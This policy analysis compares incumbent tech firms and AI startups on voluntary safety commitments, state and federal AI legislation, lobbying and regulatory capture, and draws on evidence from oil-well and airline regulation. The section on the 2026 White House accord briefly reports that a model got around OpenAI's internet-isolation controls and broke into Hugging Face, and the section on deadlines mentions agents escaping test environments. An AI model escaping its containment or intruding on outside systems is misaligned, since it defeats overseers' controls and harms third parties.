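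Publishing a document was only part of the promise. METR recorded which frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 contained all three. For example, Amazon's and xAI's had no conditions for halting development, and Cohere's had none of the three. By this stricter test, three of the eight incumbents and two of the ten startups had done what they promised. Four of the six companies have since weakened their promises to pause.

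xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months. It took six.

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, differs from the other sets of commitments because it is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

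The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and is far more detailed than the White House or Seoul texts. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, usually let independent evaluators test the model, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, as METR notes.

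About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, many of them small European firms. Among the larger developers, the incumbents Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft signed all of it, as did the startups OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. No major Chinese developer did.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the act required. A careful company might refuse for this reason, since signing could create duties that the law doesn't. But Google and Microsoft signed, even though they operate under the same law and have at least as much to lose.

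xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. It therefore accepted the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk and rejected the ones about disclosure and training data. It had released Grok 4 without a system card about three weeks earlier, and it published one in August. The timing suggests that the code may have helped, though xAI was also facing public criticism.

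The public knows little about who has followed the code. Signatories send their frameworks and reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only when that would help reduce a risk. The Commission also promised to be lenient with signatories in the first year, and it couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published a one-page agreement with six companies: the incumbents Google, Meta and Nvidia, the startups OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its other title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

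Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four parts:

1. Each company sets up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they are aligned, and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team manages those controls.
3. An external auditor checks that the controls work.
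4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company deals with the risks they identify.

Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism for isolating its models from the internet, but the model that broke into Hugging Face got around it. So the promise to have an auditor check the controls could matter more than the promise to adopt them.

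The accord's main author was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of an incumbent. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that he proposed it and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. About 14 months earlier, Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had refused to sign the European code. Meta was still willing to make promises, but it preferred a one-page accord with no penalties to a detailed code backed by a law.

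Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

It is too early to judge whether the signatories have kept their commitments. The original text had no deadlines, and the earliest deadline the companies later accepted is 31 December 2026.

### Whether incumbents sign more

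Ten of the sixteen signatories in 2023 were incumbents. This may reflect whom governments chose to approach rather than which companies were more willing to make promises, since governments tend to approach companies they already know. The next table covers the same twelve developers across all four sets. Five are incumbents (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba) and seven are startups (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, Z.ai and DeepSeek).

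| Commitments | Incumbents that signed (of 5) | Startups that signed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 4 | 6 |
| EU code, 2025 | 3 | 4, plus xAI for one chapter |
| White House, 2026 | 2 | 3 |

The incumbents had a clear lead in signing voluntary commitments only in 2023. Most of that lead was due to the startups' circumstances, since Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were all founded that year and Z.ai is Chinese. When the British and South Korean governments gathered a more international group in Seoul, six of the seven startups signed.

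The European code is the fairest test because any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe can sign it without an invitation. Three of the five incumbents and four of the seven startups signed all of it, almost the same proportion. This supports the view that incumbents sign more often than startups when governments invite them more often. However, companies don't always sign when invited, as Microsoft and Amazon showed in 2026.

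Nationality matters more than the type of company. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed none of the four, and Z.ai signed only in Seoul. Chinese developers were unlikely to be invited to an American president's lunch, so their absence in 2026 isn't evidence of their attitude to safety. All three were also among the 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

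### Whether signing predicts conduct

A signature alone is a poor guide to how a company will behave. The signatories of the 2023 commitments made nearly identical promises, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Mistral signed in Seoul and accepted the whole European code, yet it received the lowest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta refused the code and ranked fourth of nine. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the 2026 accord, but both have published safety frameworks and were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments.

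Leading developers often sign voluntary commitments and also tend to do more safety work, but one doesn't necessarily cause the other. Governments often base these commitments on practices the leaders already follow. For example, OpenAI had outsiders red-team GPT-4 before it promised the White House that it would do external red-teaming.

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that a promise can change what companies do. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered three in its first version, in August 2024, and twelve by December 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, close to the Paris deadline. Laws may have influenced later versions, but California's law requiring such frameworks didn't pass until that September. Without the Seoul commitments, four competitors would probably not have published similar documents within two weeks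 of one another.

The promise affected both incumbents and startups, but it changed their written frameworks more than their decisions about models. Several companies later released models in ways that critics said broke their own frameworks.

### What makes a promise checkable

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, so anyone could check by then whether they had. The 2023 promise to "empower" trust and safety teams had no deadline and didn't specify an observable act, so Wang and colleagues had to invent their own test for it. They recommend that future commitments set precise goals, specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suit each company's business. They also suggest a public progress report, for example after six months.

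Journalists and other outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping some important promises, such as securing its model weights or keeping its models inside their test environments. Checking these promises takes someone independent who can inspect the company's unpublished records and internal systems.

On 3 December, the White House published the 2026 accord's five deadlines, which the six companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The table shows how outsiders could check each one.

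| Deadline | Promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists, but the promise sets no minimum size or powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Whether the company has announced them |
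| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company or its auditor publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is complying | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it, though the promise is only to "aim" for this |

These deadlines improve on the September text, but they mostly require companies to set up safety arrangements rather than to make a model safer. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December, giving it a few policy documents to read and holding one short board meeting in January, even if its agents could still escape from their test environments.

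Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish, which is the largest gap. A company could keep an audit going for years without breaking its promise. A stronger commitment would require an auditor with access to the models themselves to test the controls by a fixed date and publish whether the controls worked.

The auditor's independence also matters. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor risks losing a client by reporting bad news, much as credit rating agencies depended on the issuers they rated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and could gain from rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair. According to Deutscher, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. They could end up choosing both the auditors and the standards the auditors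 apply.

The accord does not penalise companies that miss deadlines. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls this kind of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

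A company that breaks its promise could still lose customers, and the administration could put pressure on it in other ways. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it wouldn't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But such pressure works only when somebody notices the failure. Without a penalty, the accord depends even more on auditors who can see inside the companies and are free to publish what they find.

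## Who accepts regulation and whom it protects

A company loses little by abandoning an accord that carries no penalties. A law is harder to escape, so a company's response to a proposed law is better evidence of what it will accept. Supporters of incumbents expect them to accept such laws because they have dealt with regulators for decades, while sceptics expect them to use that experience to obtain rules that keep startups out.

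### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and on the auditors themselves.

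Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup programme Y Combinator, which gathered signatures from founders. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic first asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

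California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require audits or create new liability for disasters. Senator Wiener's office said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law so that they would all face the same rules. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. KQED reported that large business and technology groups still opposed the bill after Wiener narrowed it to large developers.

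According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The last of these represents Google and Meta, among others, so an incumbent can stay silent about a bill while an association it helps fund argues against it.

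New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had criticised the earlier version, saying it could impose large fines on smaller companies for technical violations. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law by the time Hochul signed it.

In 2025, Congress considered *preemption*, the use of federal law to override state law, in a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order to halt state regulation and prepare for preemption. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reported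 that the order had still not been fully carried out in May.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Overriding state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Opposed through an industry alliance | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | No clear public position | No clear public position | No clear public position | Reportedly lobbied for it |
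| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for alternatives | Supported the final version | Asked for relief from state rules |
| Anthropic | Mildly favourable after changes | Endorsed | Criticised, then supported | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Supported |
| Startup groups | Mostly opposed | Less prominent | Some campaigned against | Several in favour |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest startups, accepted state regulation more readily than the incumbents Google, Meta and Microsoft, although OpenAI took longer than Anthropic. The investors and groups that speak for smaller startups were the most consistent opponents. Long experience with regulators didn't make the incumbents more willing to support these laws.

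Companies also found the later bills easier to accept because legislators had weakened them. According to the Assembly, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. They also removed assessments of models used only internally from the public reports. OpenAI's move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting state laws in 2026 therefore partly reflects changes in the laws.

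OpenAI has also given a generous account of its record. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that it "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to consider exempting AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily gave the government access to their models. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI previously declined to endorse some of the newer California bills it now backs, and attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

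### What five companies wanted by late 2026

By the summer of 2026, most of the leading developers were asking for some form of national regulation. They disagreed about who should test a model and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop its release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five of these developers.

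| Company | Type | Main check | Could an outside body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | Independent evaluators, overseen by an agency | Yes |
| Microsoft | Incumbent | A licence from a new regulator | Yes, by refusing the licence |
| OpenAI | Startup | Testing by a federal centre | No |
| Google | Incumbent | An industry-funded body and yearly audits | Not under its initial plan |
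| Meta | Incumbent | Government access during training | No |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration before carrying passengers. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if the model poses an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three.

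In its accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) is less definite about how to do this. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests that they could start with lighter ones. An agency might impose fines, forbid further releases or restrict a model already in use, or it might have to ask a court to do so. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the model. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

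This is a big change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted California to have less power to act before harm occurred. Amodei says the risks were too uncertain then for detailed rules, and that newer models have made them clear, especially Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws. Anthropic has also become much richer since 2024 and can now afford rules that might once have threatened it, which would fit the timing too.

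OpenAI also wants mandatory testing, but would leave the release decision to the developer. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded centre would therefore not delay releases, and companies would gain from keeping it underfunded.

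The two startups also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and would preserve the right to sue under state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, criticises OpenAI's plan because policymakers would still have to build most of what would make it work, including threshold definitions and the bodies that would assess models. Congress could remove state protections before anything effective replaced them.

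In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google suggests a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate one another. The industry would fund this private organisation, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include both independent and industry directors. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Professional auditors would check this once a year using a fixed set of documents. The developer could respond to problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google expects auditors to examine the models themselves later, once suitable standards exist.

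Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to want outside testing sooner. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all called for independent tests before release and for a single body that could restrict access to dangerous models. Google's paper alone therefore gives a weaker idea of what the company might accept.

Microsoft's support for licensing dates from 2023. In Senate testimony that September, its president, Brad Smith (2023), backed two senators' plan for an independent body to license AI models according to their risk. A Microsoft policy paper that year also proposed licences for the data centres that train powerful models. In October 2026 Smith complained that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk, and called for global regulation with incident reports and an "emergency brake" for developers (Revell, 2026,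 *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). A few days later he asked for standards the public could have confidence in (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*).

Smith also has a commercial reason to want rules. The Trump administration had restricted access to two of the most advanced models, and Fortune (2026) reports that even the companies that built them had to guess at the administration's policy. Smith described this as regulation without complete or transparent rules and told the magazine that "without rules, businesses can't plan". A company can sincerely want regulation because unpredictable government intervention would cost it more.

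Meta, by contrast, opposed release delays. In an August essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that holding back American models "even by a month" could let foreign ones race ahead, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. He thought it more dangerous for one government or company to control AI than for many people to have it. He proposed giving the government access to models during training, along with help from Meta's technical staff, instead of having it screen finished models. The Cato Institute (2026) presents this as an alternative to federal screening that could take up to a month. Officials might find some problems earlier, but they would be looking at an unfinished model, and Meta could still release the final version over their objections.

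Zuckerberg promised that an independent Meta board would approve the company's criteria for releasing models and review whether it had met them. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in his essay, but seven weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which calls for them.

Microsoft and Meta, both incumbents, are near opposite ends of this range, with the two startups between them or alongside Microsoft. How companies release their models seems to explain their positions better than how old the companies are. Meta publishes the weights of some models, and once people have downloaded a model, no agency can recall it. A power to reverse releases would therefore be much harder for Meta to accept than for Anthropic, which can switch off access on its own servers. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, also opposed common limits on speed.

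### Lobbying and political spending

Companies' lobbying spending is useful evidence because making public statements costs them very little. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times its year-earlier total, according to Financial Times figures carried by the South Korean news site iNews24. In the Financial Times' analysis, both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation while gaining influence over the rules.

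Incumbents still lobby on a larger scale. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, although that covered children's safety, privacy and every other issue it lobbied on. Anthropic spent only about 0.02% of its revenue for the half-year on lobbying. Spending totals are evidence that a company wants influence, but not of which policies it supports, because lobbyists for and against a strict law file the same kind of report.

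Election spending gives a better idea of a company's aims. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund opposes what it considers restrictive state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A month later, OpenAI said it supported that law. Brockman donated as an individual, so the two positions don't formally contradict each other, but a legislator could reasonably wonder which one reflects OpenAI's aims.

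Meta set up its own funds to back state politicians friendly to AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than five times the federal lobbying spending Anthropic reported for the half-year to June. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's later proposals on testing and job losses.

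Anthropic's spending matches its public position. OpenAI's matches less well, as did Microsoft's in 2025. While Microsoft was reportedly lobbying to suspend state AI laws, its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that banning such laws could hold the field back.

### How a costly rule can help a large company

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are meant to govern. A company can weaken a rule, for example by obtaining a lower penalty or a narrower audit. It can also support a rule that hurts competitors more than itself, a strategy that Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 and economists call *raising rivals' costs*. The company can gain overall, despite the cost of complying, if the rule drives away enough competitors.

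Suppose a new law costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. If the smaller company was making a yearly profit of $15 million, it now loses $5 million a year and closes.

Its customers then have to go somewhere. If 60% of their spending moves to the large company, that company gains $60 million in sales. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after costs, it earns another $24 million, which more than covers the $20 million it pays to comply. It ends up $4 million better off. In general, its gain is

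*m* × *d* × *R* − *C*

where *R* is the revenue of the companies that close, *d* is the share of it that moves to the large company, *m* is the share of extra sales it keeps as profit, and *C* is its own cost of complying.

The gain depends on how many large companies there are. If three of them split those customers equally, each earns $8 million and pays $20 million, so all three lose money. They would still lose money if two small companies closed instead of one, but if six closed, each large company would earn $48 million and be $28 million better off.

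Costs that grow with revenue, such as sales lost to a delayed release, don't protect large companies in the same way. If an agency delays only the most capable models, the leading companies bear nearly all of that cost. They could still benefit from the testing and paperwork that accompany the delay, so the details of a rule matter more than whether a large company supports it.

### What the thresholds in SB 53 do

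SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (Goodwin, 2025). A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins notes that most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Take a startup with $100 million in revenue that has trained its best model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It is below both thresholds and has no duties as a frontier developer. A second company has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, so the whole law applies to it:

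- It publishes a safety framework, follows it and reviews it every year.
- With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
- It reports serious safety incidents to the state, and sends the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
- It gives staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.
- It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

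If all this costs the second company $4 million a year, it loses 0.2% of its revenue. The same amount would be 4% of the startup's revenue, but the startup pays nothing. In the formula above, *R* is zero because the law closes no small companies, so the large company loses the full $4 million. SB 53 raises large developers' costs and slightly improves the position of small ones.

If the startup trained its next model with 3 × 10^26 operations and still had $100 million in revenue, it would become a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a shorter report with each release. According to ZwillGen, that report includes contact details, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A competent employee could write much of it in a day.

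Few small companies reach even this group. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million. Newer chips are more efficient, but a company that can pay for such a training run can probably afford the shorter report.

The law also stops a large company from avoiding regulation through a small subsidiary. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts the revenue of any business that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's. The revenue of a small investor without control presumably wouldn't count, because otherwise a startup could lose its exemption by selling a few shares to a cloud company.

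SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were also aimed only at large frontier developers, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState. In 2025, Anthropic also suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and asked startups for their views. Its 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and added a minimum of 10^25 training operations. Research spending above $1 billion a year can still substitute for the revenue requirement, so the framework would cover a rich laboratory that had nothing to sell yet.

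Google's plan gives small developers less protection. A company would become a member of the FARO by developing a frontier model, temporarily defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Google proposes no minimum revenue. If the organisation cost $200 million a year and ten members split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million, as in the example of the small company that closed. Google neither proposes equal shares nor rules them out.

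Exemptions leave some risks uncovered. A company with little money has less to fear from a lawsuit, and SB 53 also places the fewest requirements on companies with little revenue. A small team could use far less than 10^26 operations to build a dangerous model for one narrow purpose, such as designing viruses. Google objects that counting operations covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and wants a definition based on what a model can do. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the definitions each year. A definition based on capabilities would cover more of the dangerous models, but a startup would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

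### The case that safety rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. According to iNews24, he was still warning in September 2026 that large AI companies could use safety to justify writing rules in their own favour. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar argument on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". These critics have their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, most of which benefit from light regulation.

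SB 53 doesn't fit Sacks's argument well, because it exempts the startups he says such laws would harm. But a law can still affect startups that it exempts. Many startups build products on free models from larger companies. They opposed SB 1047 partly because Meta might have stopped publishing its models if it could be sued over what other people did with them. If Meta had stopped, these startups would have lost an important supplier, even though the bill itself would have required nothing of them.

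Developers of open models have the most to lose from a requirement to withdraw an unsafe model. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has asked Washington to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises the concern that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. A rule that kept those models out of American businesses would be worth far more to OpenAI and Anthropic than the small sums in the SB 53 example.

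OpenAI has tried to answer this objection. Lehane wants the national rules to apply to a handful of rich laboratories and not to be used to restrict open models. But OpenAI's blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. If the testing centre were busy, a startup could release a frontier model to the public after the deadline but might still be unable to sell it to the government. OpenAI would be less likely to wait because it already has a relationship with the centre.

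A company can benefit as much from influencing how AI problems are defined as from getting an exemption. Tech Policy Press criticises Google's plan because it would assign frontier risks to a special regulator and leave everyday harms mostly to existing law. By proposing this split, Google helps decide what counts as an AI problem. Most of its AI income comes from products in everyday use, where its plan would add less new regulation.

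According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, and openly argued that making such practices mandatory would stop competitors from abandoning them to gain an edge. This would raise rivals' costs, since a competitor without a framework would have to write one while Anthropic would change little. But the competitors in question are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* quotes Anthropic's worry that stronger models will bring "growing incentives to dial back" safety programmes. If each company cuts precautions because the others might, a rule that binds all of them protects both the public and the most careful company.

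Anthropic's later proposal would cost it more. It would give an agency the power to block releases, and the agency would most often examine the most capable models, some of which Anthropic sold in late 2026. Even a two-week delay could cost the company far more than it would gain if a few small competitors closed. If Anthropic only wanted to burden smaller rivals, it could have proposed expensive paperwork for every developer without any power to block releases. Its executives may still expect their models to pass more easily than a competitor's, and helping to design the test would improve those models' chances.

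A rule can benefit a company and still improve safety, as laws requiring seat belts do for the companies that make them. Critics of a proposed AI law therefore need to show that it would do little for safety, or that a fairer version would do as much. For SB 53, the evidence of regulatory capture points more to weak rules than to high barriers to entry. The law exempts small developers, and amendments lowered the penalties and narrowed the duties for large ones. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

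Legislators can also keep a safety test while removing much of the advantage it gives large companies. If they funded a regulator with a 0.2% levy on revenue, Anthropic would pay about $136 million a year and a company with $100 million in revenue would pay $200,000. The regulator could then test both companies' models without charging either a fee, and neither would choose its own evaluator. A large company that wanted the rule for its safety benefits would have little reason to object to the levy.

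## What other industries show

Companies have been selling frontier models for only about four years, so nobody can yet measure how a rule changes AI developers' behaviour over many years. Airlines, power stations and oil companies have much longer records, and economists have used those records to study how a company's size, finances and rivals affect its safety. Most of these studies test one of the reasons people give for trusting incumbents, such as wealth or experience, and few compare old companies with new ones.

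### Oil companies too small to pay for damage

Texas has thousands of oil and gas producers, and around 2000, four in five had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. A company that size could leave its old wells unsealed, go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for sealing them, which made it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

A 2001 law required every producer to have a bond or insurance against such costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effect. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Insurers set premiums according to a company's ability to pay for damage and its safety history, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains, so a small company with a bad record faced the biggest bill. Many small companies left the industry:

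| Producers by size | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Companies that left after the rule took effect abandoned 65% fewer unsealed wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rule, and estimated a 51% fall in blowouts. The blowout figures cover whole states, so they can't show which companies improved.

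Part of the improvement came from companies changing their practices and part from the worst ones closing. Most of the closed companies' production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. This is good evidence that a company takes less care when it can't pay for the harm it causes, and it gives some support to the case for large companies winning. But "large" in Texas meant taking in more than about $1 million a year, and even Mistral takes in far more than that.

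Wealth doesn't guarantee that a company will pay, either. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a later study by Boomhower, Catherine Hausman and Sarah Armitage of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. Idle wells that have changed hands are 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed within five years than those that haven't. Small companies sometimes buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, but a sale also lets a rich company pass the cost of sealing a well to a buyer that may never pay.

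An AI developer could similarly leave the riskiest uses of its model, such as companion chatbots for teenagers, to a startup with little money, under a contract that makes the startup responsible for any harm. The lawsuits over Character.AI ended in settlements, so they won't establish how much a richer partner owes.

Like the Texas producers, small AI developers could face a serious accident that costs more than they own, but their insurance would be harder to price. A Texas insurer could look up a driller's past violations and knew roughly what it costs to seal a well, typically $20,000 to $180,000. An insurer covering AI-assisted biological attacks would have almost no past claims to learn from. A similar rule for AI would therefore work best for frequent, moderate harms.

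### Airlines short of money

A company that can pay for an accident may still cut precautions when money is tight. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for evidence of this in the records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. A crash is expensive and would lower profits in the year it happened, so using the same year's margin could make low profits look like a cause of accidents.

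An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Accidents are rare, so the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more.

Good managers might be better at both making money and preventing crashes, which would produce the same pattern even if profits had no effect on safety. To check, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link became stronger, and an airline tended to have more accidents after years when its profits were below its average.

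The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines. For the six largest, Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents, possibly because large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year or because federal inspectors watch them more closely. The accident data were too limited to confirm the difference, but reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 supported it. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports, though careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

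Rose also tested experience, another advantage people attribute to incumbents, measuring it by the total distance an airline had flown. Experience made no clear difference in the main accident estimates, but more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, and an extra 2.5 billion miles was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents. Experience probably helped, but the evidence is mixed even in an industry where every airline does much the same job for decades. AI developers have less chance to learn from experience because each new model can fail in ways the last one couldn't.

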